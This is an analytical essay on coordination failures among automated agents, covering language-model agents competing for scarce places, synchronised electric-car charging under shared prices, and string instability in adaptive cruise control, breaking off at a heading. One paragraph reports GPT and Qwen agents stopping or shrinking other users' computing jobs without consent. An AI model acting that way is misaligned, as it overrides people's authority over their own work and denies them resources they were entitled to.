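In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, the physicist Neil Johnson studied seven agents competing for one to six places. The agents were six small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with one model used twice. He chose small models because cars and other devices may have to run them without a reliable internet connection. The models have 124 million to 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

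Each model received the number of requests in each of the last ten rounds as a string of digits and predicted the next digit. A separate program, which knew C, added up the probabilities that the model gave to the digits from 0 to C. This sum, $f$, is the model's forecast probability that there will be room. Each agent also had a disposition $d$ between 0 and 1, and requested a place with probability

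$$d f + (1-d)(1-f).$$

An agent with $d = 1$ follows its model's forecast and one with $d = 0$ does the opposite. Agents scored a point for requesting when there was room or holding back when there was an overload, and lost a point otherwise. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Population |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin flips with probability C/N |
| 2 | Identical models whose dispositions change through trial and error |
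| 3 | Different models that always follow their forecasts |
| 4 | Different models whose dispositions change through trial and error |
| 5 | As level 4, but agents also form groups with others of similar disposition |

Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 mathematically. For the other levels, he ran 500 rounds from each of 20 random starting points at every capacity, discarding the first 50 rounds of each run.

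When C/N was below about 0.5, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 the most. Above about 0.6, levels 4 and 5 had almost none. At level 5, the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, plus one loner. With two places, this grouping reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points compared with level 4. Johnson attributes the reduction to the grouping limiting how many agents move together. When places were plentiful, grouping increased overload, by 8.9 points with 15 agents and C/N at 0.67. He concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical cheap firmware, while seven cars sharing five stations should use diverse models that learn.

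The experiment gives little support for that advice. Level 1 has the ratio C/N built into its access probability, so its average demand equals capacity at every C. Agents at the other levels are given neither C nor N. Cheap firmware would match level 1 only if someone counted the cars and chargers and updated the ratio whenever either number changed.

The crossover near 0.5 may also have little to do with sophistication. At levels 4 and 5, the starting dispositions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and add up to 3.5. If the models' forecasts agree, expected demand is $3.5f + 3.5(1-f) = 3.5$, whatever the forecast and whatever the capacity. Dispositions change later, but Johnson reports that demand at level 5 stayed around three or four even when there were more places. A population like that will overload a small resource and fit inside a large one. Seven agents that each flip a fair coin do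 the same:

| Places (C) | Overload with probability C/7 | Overload with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between three and four places, where C/N is about 0.5. With one place, the fair coins produce an overload in 94% of rounds, close to the 91.5% that Johnson measured at level 5. Overload is low at high capacity, but demand of about 3.5 leaves more than two of six places idle.

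Johnson's claim that some individuals profit from scarcity depends on how he scores the game, because an agent can win without requesting a place. With one place, the level 5 agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of rounds. But a request can win only when there is no overload, which happened in 8.5% of rounds. These agents therefore won at least 75% of all rounds by not making a request, which for a car means not getting charged.

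The comparison between levels 4 and 5 is more convincing because both used the same models and starting points. It shows that grouping can reduce overload when places are scarce, at least among models that only continue a string of digits and have two options. A real car could also queue, charge more slowly or come back later.

### More capable models in the same game

Johnson cites his work with Mori as evidence that the problem also affects larger models. Mori and Johnson told each agent how many players and places there were. With four agents and two places, GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models from the same companies. Agents choosing at random, each with a probability of 1/2 (places divided by players), would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

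Random choice at C/N is a hard benchmark for selfish agents to match. Under the game's scoring, if all four agents use the same probability, the equilibrium is for each to request the resource 65% of the time, which overloads it in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as rational selfish players would, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. With seven agents and two places, the equilibrium overloads the resource in 45% of rounds, compared with 32% for random choice at C/N. As with route choice, better reasoning only brings selfish agents closer to their equilibrium, which here is worse for the system than random choice.

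The comparison between large and small models is also weak because the runs differed in agents' assigned personalities and in how randomness was added. Personality had a large effect, with overload among three agents competing for one place ranging from 25% for cautious agents to 89% for optimistic ones. Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The paper places 19 of 20 agents from its four-agent runs with large models in a category whose members requested during an overload in 21% of rounds on average. With two places, an overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents, so an overload rate of 72.5% implies an average of at least 54% per agent. The figures may come from different runs.

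*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* describes a better-controlled test on newer models. Nine agents each had one job to complete and one round left. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two, and the agents had just received proof that A was working again. All nine agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol chose A, so the group completed six jobs and B went unused. With the other eight at A, an agent had a two-in-three chance of completing its job there but was certain to complete it at B. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%, the group would have completed 7.40 jobs on average.

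The researchers then gave each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for. Sol's average rose from 6.00 jobs to 7.25, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rose from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine agents received the same number, Sol's average fell to 5.12, so the improvement came from the differences between agents. Haiku did not use the numbers until a rule assigned each number to a service, and then it averaged 7.46 jobs. Neither the numbers nor the rule is needed when capacity is less tight. With six jobs instead of nine, or with two rounds left instead of one, sending every agent to A did not reduce the number of jobs completed.

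### One agent per user or one for everyone

A single coordinator can avoid these problems by assigning the places itself. Paliskara and colleagues compared coordinators with teams in 77 scenarios, usually running each 20 times. Besides the clinic and the computing budget, the scenarios covered group orders or bookings and a queue for merging software changes. The models could handle any single request, so differences between the arrangements should mostly reflect coordination.

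In one of the computing scenarios, four users wanted 288 million tokens, the units of text that a model produces, from a budget of 100 million. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good collective score doesn't rule out treatment that users would object to.

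A clear order of priority helped in the merge queue, where four users each wanted a software fix included before a deadline but there was not enough capacity to test all four. Teams running Opus 5 achieved 81% of the best possible value, and the coordinator achieved 92%. In a smaller test, teams reached about 97% once every agent knew the release manager's priorities, and Opus 5 did about as well without a lead agent.

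Part of the problem in the clinic was that Opus 5 agents often booked urgent patients for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator succeeded 84.3% of the time but did not have those instructions, so the result does not show that separate agents are better. Messages between agents did not reliably help. Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5% of the time with messages and 81.0% without them, although agents without messages could still read shared patient notes.

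Timing was the main difficulty in group orders and bookings. The coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94% of team runs, the request was sent to the agent placing the order, but the agent had seen it by the time it committed to the order in only 47–67%. A software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, while simply repeating the runs fixed 46%.

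These repairs suggest that separate agents can often do as well as a coordinator if they have the right rules. However, each repair suited one setting, and the researchers designed it after observing what went wrong. If cars and chargers come from competing companies, there may be nobody to observe the failures and design repairs.

### Better reasoning or better rules

In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) asks which failures a more capable model can fix and which need a change in the rules. These rules, which Han calls institutions, determine who receives which information, which reports count, how a shared record changes and how agents can use it. Han compared small models that had such rules with larger models that did not, and also tested broken versions of the rules to check that any gain came from the rules themselves.

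One task had 12 possible answers and 16 clues divided among several workers. Three workers with two clues each led to the right answer 26% of the time. Four workers with four different clues each covered all 16 and led to the right answer every time. With these rules, a model with 8 billion parameters beat one with 70 billion by 58 percentage points using the same number of calls, because the larger model did not receive all the clues.

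Rules also helped when reports were unreliable. When several reports repeated the same mistake, checking each one against its original evidence gave the small model a 68-point advantage over the large one. In a simulation with dishonest agents, auditing 10% of reports raised accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, which was better than making the agents more capable without audits. Penalties had no effect when audits could not detect a lie. The audit results come only from simulation. Real language models never misreported in 2,400 decisions, so Han could not test whether audits would deter them from doing so.

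Some rules were unnecessary for stronger models. In three tasks, on keeping records current, finding the right expert and handling strategic reports, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with valid rules than with broken ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better with valid rules, and DeepSeek V3.2 did much better. The test was small, but it suggests that rules which only organise available information may lose their value as models improve.

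In Han's tasks, every agent should reach the same right answer, but agents competing for places need to reach different answers. Seven identical cars with perfect reasoning and the same data have no basis for deciding which two should charge. A random number, a rota or an order of priority can provide that basis.

Whether agents then keep to the arrangement depends on their incentives. With nine jobs and two services, a split of seven and two is stable, because a job at A has a six-in-seven chance of succeeding and would have only a two-in-three chance if it moved to B, while a job at B is certain to succeed. Taking turns at the two chargers is not stable if a lottery allocates them when too many cars arrive. A car that turns up out of turn then has a two-in-three chance of charging, compared with none if it waits. The rota therefore needs chargers that won't serve cars out of turn, or a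 price that makes waiting worthwhile.

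## Price signals and synchronised electricity demand

Pricing can lead some drivers to wait for a charger, with no need for a rota. Electricity suppliers similarly lower their prices when demand is low or wind and sun are plentiful. Customers who shift their consumption to those hours take part in demand response. Electric cars suit it well because most are parked at home all night and need only an hour or two of charging to replace the energy used in a day's driving.

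People and firms often respond weakly to price signals. Brylle, Andersen and Madsen (2026), in *Scaling Demand-Side Flexibility Through Dynamic Tariffs*, classify 94.5% of the industrial customers in Denmark's largest distribution network as insensitive to price, though they expect automation to change this. Self-scheduling chargers on the same tariff all respond to it every night.

### Ten thousand chargers at midnight

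If the price falls at midnight and 10,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each switch on at that moment, demand jumps by 70 megawatts (MW). This is a synchronised response, in which many agents do the same thing at the same time because they share a signal, a setting or software. If each charger first waits a random time of up to 600 seconds, about 17 start each second, and demand rises by about 0.12 MW per second (70 ÷ 600).

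In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require this delay. By default, a charger must wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its charging rate. It must also allow the maximum delay to be adjusted remotely, up to 1,800 seconds. The owner can cancel the delay, and it does not apply when the charger is providing a response service to the grid, because a response ten minutes late would be of little use.

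The randomised delay rule prevents a sudden jump in demand when a cheap period begins. *Randomised Delay*, by the charging company Electric Miles, gives the same explanation. A million chargers starting together would add 7,000 MW at once and lower the grid's frequency. With the delay, they add about 12 MW per second, so the system operator has minutes to bring in more supply. The rule also covers reductions in charging, because a fleet that stopped all at once would raise the frequency.

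However, the delay does not lower the peak. By ten past midnight all 10,000 cars are charging, and if each needs three hours, demand stays at 70 MW until three o'clock. Charging half the cars from midnight to three and the other half from three to six would cut the peak to 35 MW, but someone would have to assign each car to a shift.

A national grid can absorb 70 MW more easily than a local transformer can absorb its share. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, use an old formula for the capacity a transformer needs:

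$$q_T = \sum_i (\bar q_i + \lambda K_i \sigma_i).$$

Here $\bar q_i$ is the average peak demand of household $i$, $\sigma_i$ is how much its demand varies, $K_i$ is how strongly that variation coincides with the neighbours', and $\lambda$ is a safety margin. A transformer can be fairly small if households peak at different times. Car chargers increase $\sigma_i$, because they draw 5 to 12 kW in homes that might otherwise never use more than 5 kW. A cheap hour shared by all the households also increases $K_i$.

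### When prices chase demand

The chargers' response can also change the price. Suppose the 10,000 cars can charge at 1 a.m. or 4 a.m., other demand is the same in both hours, and the supplier sets each night's prices from the demand it recorded on earlier nights. On the first night, 60% of the cars charge at 1 a.m. The supplier raises the 1 a.m. price, and some cars move to 4 a.m. If too many move, 4 a.m. becomes the more expensive hour and they move back.

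Let $e_k$ be the share of cars charging at 1 a.m. on night $k$, minus one half. A simple model of the loop is

$$e_{k+1} = e_k - h\,e_{k-d}.$$

The strength of the reaction, $h$, is how steeply the price rises with demand multiplied by how many cars move for a given price difference. The supplier's data are $d$ nights late. With no delay, each night multiplies the imbalance by $1-h$, so it dies away if $h$ is between 0 and 2 and grows if $h$ is larger. For the imbalance to die away when the data are late, $h$ has to be below 1 with a delay of one night and below about 0.62 with a delay of two.

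The table shows the percentage of cars charging at 1 a.m.

| Night | h = 0.5, no delay | h = 1.5, no delay | h = 0.5, one night late | h = 1.5, one night late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 55 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 4 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 50 | 30 |
| 5 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| 6 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| 7 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 48.8 | 86.3 |

A fleet that reacts strongly settles within a week if the data are up to date, but if the data arrive a night late, the same reaction causes swings that grow until almost the whole fleet is moving back and forth.

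When devices are identical, the slightest price difference shifts the demand of all of them. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) describes how this could disrupt an electricity market. A large fleet of identical home batteries would charge until prices were equal across the cheap hours. Charging then costs the same in each of these hours, so a retailer cannot predict how many batteries will charge in each. If one hour becomes slightly cheaper, every battery charges in that hour. Once retailers expect this, that hour becomes the most expensive, and the batteries switch to another. Variety among the batteries makes their combined response predictable and removes the problem.

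Another remedy is to limit how fast devices adapt, which lowers $h$. Ramchurn, Vytelingum and colleagues demonstrated this in 2011, in simulations based on average consumption in Britain's 26 million homes. Software agents that all optimised against the same price could create new peaks. When the agents instead adjusted the timing of their loads gradually as prices changed, peak household demand fell by up to 17%. The drawback is a slower response when conditions change. In the model above with no delay, removing 90% of an imbalance takes four nights at $h = 0.5$ and 22 nights at $h = 0.1$.

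### Fixed prices and prices that respond

Simulations give different estimates of how large the new peaks would be, mainly because they model prices differently. *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (Hein, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) assumes that charging has no effect on the price. It models a winter week on a rural German network with 99 connections, of which 30% have an electric car, 30% a heat pump and 30% solar panels.

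| How the devices run | Peak load (% of transformer rating) |
|---|---|
| No cars or heat pumps | 38 |
| Cars start at 6 p.m. or on arrival | 138 |
| Cars start at random times around 6 p.m. | 79 |
| Each device minimises its own cost | 253 |
| Same, with a grid fee that varies by time of day | 253 |
| Central control, lowest cost | 102 |
| Central control, lowest peak | 38 |

Random starts kept the transformer within its rating because they were spread over several hours rather than the ten minutes in the British rule. However, these cars charged around the evening peak regardless of the price. Central control aimed at the lowest peak did best, but it requires one controller with access to every car and heat pump.

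The grid fee made no difference in that week. Over the 104 weeks of prices in which the fee applied, the peak fell inside the reduced-fee hours in 99 weeks with the fee and 53 without it. The peak kept at least 89.8% of its height. Adding a second shared price mostly changed the hour at which the devices acted together. Harsh assumptions partly explain the peaks, since the heat pumps in the main runs were identical and oversized. But cars alone pushed the transformer to 478% of its rating when 90% of homes had a car.

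Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, argues that simulations exaggerate rebound peaks when they use fixed prices, which do not respond to demand, as 34 of 38 earlier simulations did. Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of them with a car that charges when electricity is cheap and can sell it back when it is expensive. With fixed prices, the local peak rose by 260%, after adjusting for the cars' extra consumption, but it rose by only 5% when the wholesale price responded to 9.5 million such cars across the country. As more cars charge in the cheapest hour, its price rises until other hours cost the same, so the cars spread their charging over more hours and charge more slowly.

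This result assumes that retailers correctly forecast how the cars will respond, but Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that retailers do not yet do so. It also assumes that cars are spread evenly. An ideal road toll varies by road, but Germany has one wholesale price, which cannot protect a street where far more people than average own electric cars. When only a quarter of local networks had these fleets, the peak in those networks rose by 78%. It rose by 43% in a scenario for 2035 with much more wind and solar power, because low prices then last longer and respond less to demand.

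Hirth's simulation is therefore more realistic for a country where such cars are common everywhere and retailers have learned to predict their charging. A neighbourhood that buys electric cars early is closer to the fixed-price case, since its charging barely affects the national price.

### Peaks in homes and substations

Synchronised demand has already overloaded a Danish substation in an area with many electric cars. Brylle and colleagues found that load there rose as much as 50% above the transformer's rating. Of the hours above that rating, 76% fell between midnight and 6 a.m., when electricity was cheapest, and almost none fell between 5 and 9 p.m., which the network's tariff treats as the peak. The tariff made the problem worse by adding its own discount at night. This is direct evidence from real equipment, though from only one residential substation.

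Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, recorded charging in 96 British homes, typically on tariffs with a cheap period from 11:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. They used the data to simulate networks of 120 and 205 homes. A new peak formed at around 1 a.m. once about 20% of homes had electric cars. It exceeded the evening peak above 30%, and reached 2.4 to 4 times its size at the highest shares of cars. The reported overloads occurred only in the simulations.

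Home batteries produce similar peaks. *The overlooked price feedback* describes a British trial with 708 installations in low-income households. With the batteries, the average household's demand from the grid peaked at 2 a.m., when the tariff's cheapest hours began. These ran until 5 a.m. The new peak was about 40% higher than the household's evening peak before it had a battery.

The British homes had cheap hours set in advance, so the price could not rise when everyone charged at once. Their new demand peaks are good evidence of synchronised response, but they cannot confirm or refute Hirth's prediction about prices that respond to demand. For the same reason, they could not have shown the night-to-night oscillation in the table of charging shares.

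Brylle and colleagues conclude that network tariffs should follow conditions at each transformer. *Dynamic Grid Tariffs for Electric Vehicle Charging* reports an experiment with a version of this at public chargers in Utrecht. The network charge had three levels, which depended on the load on the local transformer, and the charging operator minimised the sum of this charge and the wholesale price. The operator could draw only limited power at the lower levels, which prevented a delayed peak. According to Hirth's review, congestion fell from 1.6% to 1.3% of the time. Of the six field studies of electric cars in that review, this is the only one without a new peak.

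Setting different prices for different users also has drawbacks. The network company has to measure the load on every transformer and send out prices quickly enough to avoid the oscillation that late data can cause. Neighbours on different transformers may pay different amounts for charging at the same hour. Bailey and colleagues expect customers and regulators to resist prices that vary by household and by hour. A simpler version gives groups of customers different cheap periods, but somebody then has to decide who gets the convenient ones.

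### Agreeing on schedules before charging starts

Cars can also settle their charging schedules in advance by exchanging messages with a coordinator. *Decentralized Charging Control for Large Populations of Plug-in Electric Vehicles* (Ma, Callaway and Hiskens, 2010) proposed a method that fills the overnight valley, the hours when other demand is low. The coordinator sends every car a forecast of other demand and the current average charging plan. Each car calculates its cheapest plan at the resulting prices, including a penalty for deviating from the average, and sends it back. The coordinator averages the new plans and repeats the process until they stop changing.

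If $u_t$ is the car's charging in hour $t$, $\bar u_t$ the announced average and $p_t$ the price, the car minimises

$$\sum_t \left[p_t u_t + \delta\,(u_t - \bar u_t)^2\right]$$

while charging the total it needs. The constant $\delta$ sets the size of the penalty. The solution, as long as no charger reaches its power limit, is

$$u_t = \bar u_t - \frac{p_t - \mu}{2\delta},$$

where $\mu$ is the average price over the hours available. The car therefore moves some charging out of the expensive hours and into the cheap ones, and moves less if the penalty is large.

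Ma and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, there is exactly one equilibrium, that it almost fills the valley, and that the process reaches it if a further condition holds. That condition is easy to derive for identical cars and a price that rises by $\beta$ for each extra kilowatt of demand per car. Each round then multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $1 - \beta/2\delta$, so the plans converge if

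$$\delta > \beta/4.$$

This is the earlier feedback loop with no delay and $h = \beta/2\delta$. The penalty has the same effect as limiting how fast devices adapt.

For example, suppose other demand is 3 kW per car in the first hour and 1 kW in the second, each car needs 6 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and $\beta = 2$. Total demand is level when each car takes 2 kWh in the first hour and 4 kWh in the second. If the cars start with 3 kWh in each hour, they reach this level plan in one round with a penalty of $\delta = 1$, and halve their distance from it each round with $\delta = 2$. With $\delta = 0.5$, charging in the first hour alternates between 3 and 1 kWh forever. With a penalty below 0.5, the swings grow until they reach the chargers' limits.

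The swings do no harm to the grid, because they occur in messages before any car starts charging. The negotiation requires reliable communication and several rounds of calculation, and it must be repeated when many drivers change their plans. A cable in one street can also be overloaded even when the region's total demand is level. *Decentralized Charging Control of Electric Vehicles in Residential Distribution Networks* (Liu, Phanivong and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with a method that fills the valley in demand while respecting the limits of local equipment and voltage.

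Negotiation also depends on participants announcing their plans honestly. One car among thousands has almost no influence on the average, but a company with thousands of cars could announce heavy charging at 2 a.m., wait for others to move their charging to other hours, and then use less than it announced and pay a lower price.

Local energy markets, in which neighbours trade electricity, face the same difficulty but have the advantage of a price that follows local demand. In a simulation by Flath and Gottwalt that Hirth reviews, such a price cut the peak need for reserve power in a 900-household network well below its level under a flat tariff. A local price fixed in advance increased that peak more than tenfold.

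Simple market designs assume that households report their plans truthfully. Suppose a local market pays £1 to any household that postpones charging at 6 p.m. A household that never intended to charge then can claim the payment without reducing the load on the cable. A meter records what the household used, but not what it would have used without the payment. Basing payments only on measured consumption avoids this problem, but then the market can no longer buy a reduction directly.

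Trading software could also undermine a market without making false reports. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical electricity market in which programs buy because the price is rising. A higher price reduces demand in the charging examples, but here it would increase demand, so the price could climb far above the cost of generation and then collapse.

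### Direct control by an aggregator

An aggregator, a company that manages many customers' devices together, can assign charging times directly, so it does not need a price to stagger the cars' charging. Bailey and colleagues compared price incentives with direct scheduling in a randomised trial of 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada, in 2023. One group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kWh for charging at home during off-peak hours. A second group earned the same rate for all home charging but let an app decide when to charge. The control group paid a flat rate.

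The off-peak reward cut peak-hour overloads by about 70% but increased off-peak overloads by 133%. Managed charging cut peak-hour overloads by 66% with no increase at other times. The highest demand on a transformer serving ten cars was on average 24% above the control group's with the reward and 17% below it with managed charging. Few real transformers served that many electric cars, so the researchers randomly assigned cars to virtual ones. They think real neighbours, with similar routines, might charge together more often.

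Drivers seemed to tolerate losing control, overriding the app in only 44 of 5,743 managed sessions. But 20 of the 70 managed cars left the trial, compared with nine of the 70 in the reward group. Nine of the 20 left after a software problem cut the app's connection to Tesla cars, so it is unclear how many drivers disliked the arrangement. The problem also showed a weakness of central control, since the aggregator loses a car whenever the connection fails. Customers also have to share data about their charging and may expect payment for it.

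Whether an aggregator prevents peaks depends largely on its goal. In the British trial by Samende and colleagues, an aggregator scheduled the cars to minimise each customer's bill, without information about the network, and the 1 a.m. peak still appeared. The researchers propose that the network company give each aggregator a share of local capacity that varies with conditions. The aggregator would earn a fee for each kWh within its share, could lose some of that money for exceeding it, and would earn a bonus for spreading demand more evenly.

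## Automated vehicles in a line of traffic

Slow responses make a disturbance grow from one car to the next in a lane of traffic, much as late data made chargers' demand swings grow from one night to the next. Suppose a car slows suddenly from 30 metres per second to 28, and the driver behind does the same two seconds later. In those two seconds the gap shrinks by 4 metres. A driver who likes to stay 1.5 seconds behind wants a gap only 3 metres shorter at the lower speed, so the second driver is now a metre too close and has to drop below 28 metres per second for a while. The third driver therefore has to react to a larger slowdown than the second did, and the slowdown keeps growing down the line until a car has to stop.

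A stop-and-go wave is a stretch of slow or standing traffic that moves backwards along the road as cars join it at the back and leave at the front. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) gives its speed as 10–20 kilometres per hour. Waves can keep their shape for tens of kilometres, and cars may leave one at a rate up to 25% below the road's capacity. A wave can start without anyone driving badly. Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, simulated 22 cars following the same rule around a ring, and waves appeared and persisted.

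### A car-following law

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, used a simple law to describe how a car follows another. Without its allowance for sensor delay, it is

$$\dot v = k_1\,(s - \eta - t_h v) + k_2\,(v_{\text{lead}} - v).$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $\dot v$ its acceleration, $s$ the gap to the car in front and $\eta$ the gap at a standstill. The time gap $t_h$ is the number of seconds the car aims to stay behind the car in front, not counting $\eta$. The first term corrects the gap and the second matches the speed of the car in front. The second term alone would not be enough, because two cars at equal speed would keep the same gap even if they were almost touching.

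Now let the leader's speed rise and fall slightly at frequency $\omega$. The follower's speed also rises and falls, and the size of its swing divided by the leader's is $|\Gamma(\omega)|$, where

$$|\Gamma(\omega)|^2 = \frac{k_1^2 + k_2^2\omega^2}{(k_1-\omega^2)^2 + (k_1 t_h + k_2)^2\omega^2}.$$

A line of cars has string stability if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes from vehicle to vehicle, so this ratio must not exceed 1 at any frequency. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

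$$k_1 t_h^2 + 2k_2 t_h \ge 2.$$

Sensor delay makes the requirement stricter. A car that keeps the same distance at every speed has $t_h = 0$, so it cannot meet the requirement.

Small changes in a disturbance compound as it passes from car to car. If each car amplifies it by 10%, twenty cars multiply it by $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7, so a slowdown of 3 kilometres per hour becomes one of about 20. If each car instead shrinks it by 10%, only 12% is left after twenty cars.

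A single car with this law can still seem to work perfectly. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are positive and there is no delay, it always settles at the right gap behind a leader driving at constant speed. The amplification affects only the people in the cars behind it.

### Short gaps, comfort and capacity

The condition can be met with a long time gap or a strong response to speed differences. The table compares these options for $k_1 = 0.05$ and no delay. The braking column is for a car that is at its target gap and closing on its leader at 3 metres per second. The last column is for traffic moving at a steady 30 metres per second, where each car and its standstill gap together take up 10 metres.

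| Time gap (s) | Smallest stable $k_2$ (per second) | Braking (m/s²) | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.65 | 5.0 | 3,860 |
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 2.9 | 2,700 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 1.9 | 1,960 |
| 2.0 | 0.45 | 1.4 | 1,540 |
| 2.5 | 0.34 | 1.0 | 1,270 |

Short gaps fit more cars on the road, but the line stays stable only if each car brakes hard for small differences in speed. A car that responds more gently needs a longer gap, which reduces capacity. Combining gentle responses with short gaps makes the car comfortable, but the line then amplifies disturbances, and the resulting waves cancel some of the capacity gained. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) concludes that manufacturers have put comfort first. This is to be expected, since a buyer notices harsh braking on a test drive but cannot notice what happens ten cars back.

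### Tests of commercial cruise control

Adaptive cruise control follows the car in front using only the car's own sensors, usually radar. Early simulations predicted large benefits. In one reviewed by Korbmacher and colleagues, congestion almost disappeared when 20% of cars had it. But the researchers had to assume how the controllers behaved, because manufacturers do not publish them.

Gunter and colleagues instead measured the behaviour of seven 2018 models from two manufacturers, driving them for more than 1,200 miles behind a lead car. They fitted the law above (with delay) to each model and found all seven string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap setting. The left-hand side of the stability condition needs to be at least 2, but with their fitted values it lies between 0.30 and 0.90, even ignoring delay. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems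 using field data* (2019) had already found a luxury electric saloon to be string unstable.

They then lined up seven identical cars behind a leader that slowed from 50 miles per hour to 44. Each car braked harder than the one before it. The last fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control worked, and the system handed control back to the driver. The slowdown had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, or about 23% per car. The fitted model had predicted a slowdown of only 21 mph, so it probably underestimates how much slowdowns grow along a line of cars.

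*Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) analysed later track tests, run in Sweden and Hungary in 2019 with fleets of five and ten commercial cars, and also found their cruise control string unstable. In another study that Korbmacher and colleagues review, seven cars with cruise control and lane-centring covered almost 500 kilometres on public roads. Lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable, with a risk of collision. Longer gaps help, though studies differ on whether any commercial setting is long enough.

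It is less clear whether these systems are worse than human drivers. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* found 87.5% of its estimates for manual driving on the stable side of the threshold, and Korbmacher and colleagues say that cruise control often does worse than human drivers. But ordinary drivers produce waves on ring roads without automation, and Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems might still amplify them less than drivers do. Drivers on a test track may also pay more attention than they would in everyday traffic.

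There is also no good evidence that newer models behave differently. Korbmacher and colleagues state that current commercial systems are not string stable, but the newest tests of commercial systems in their review date from 2021, so cars sold since then could be better or worse.

### Cruise control with messages

Cooperative cruise control adds messages from other vehicles. A message can report the leader's braking as it begins, before radar can detect the change in speed. This adds the leader's acceleration to the right-hand side of the law above. If the message arrived instantly and the follower could copy that acceleration in full, $|\Gamma|$ would never exceed 1 at any time gap. Real messages and brakes have delays, so some gap is still necessary.

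Cooperative cruise control performed much better than ordinary cruise control in the tests that Korbmacher and colleagues review. One test compared both systems on the same four cars, and only the cooperative one was stable. Another cut the time gap between cars from the usual 1.1–2.2 seconds to 0.6. A car does not need to receive messages from the whole line, since a comparison of several arrangements found that messages from the car directly ahead provided most of the desired benefit. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) used data from two vehicles ahead, and its simulated four-vehicle platoon was string stable.

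These were small groups of specially prepared cars. On an ordinary road, the system needs the car in front to send messages too. If 10% of cars have the system and are spread at random, only 1% of all cars both have it and follow a car that has it. Korbmacher and colleagues doubt that it will spread soon, and would prefer that manufacturers improve the ordinary version in the meantime.

### One controlled car on a ring road

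Controlling the speed of a few cars might be enough to smooth the flow of many others. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around. They told the drivers to follow as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened. Stop-and-go waves appeared in every run. The researchers then changed how one car's speed was controlled. The other drivers knew that this car would switch between manual and automatic control, but were told to concentrate on their driving and not try to guess which was in use.

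In the first run, software held the car at a set speed unless the gap ahead became too short. In the second, a trained driver did the same by watching the speedometer. An outside observer supplied the speed in both runs. In the third run, no observer was needed because the software set its target speed to the car's own average over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap, and went slightly faster when the gap was long. The table compares the first period in which waves were present to the best period under control.

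| Run | Spread of speeds (standard deviation) | Fuel use | Hard braking per vehicle-km | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, set speed | −80.8% | −42.5% | 8.58 to 0.12 | +14.1% |
| Trained driver | −49.5% | −22.1% | 9.50 to 2.27 | +9.8% |
| Software, own average | −54.7% | −28.1% | 9.66 to 2.47 | −2.5% |

The evidence for smoothing traffic is strong, at least on a ring. In the first two runs, the traffic wave returned when the control ended. The result also depended on the car's set speed. A speed of 7.5 metres per second worked best. At 8 metres per second, the car was faster than the traffic, so it kept having to slow down and brought the wave back.

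The gain in flow is doubtful. In the first run, flow was 2,085 vehicles per hour in the best controlled period and 2,133 after the researchers switched the control off. Flow fell in the third run. Choosing the best period also makes all the figures look better, and there were only three runs of seven to ten minutes each. A ring is an easy case too, because nobody can overtake or cut in, and the controlled car is never more than 260 metres from any car it influences.

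### A hundred cars near Nashville

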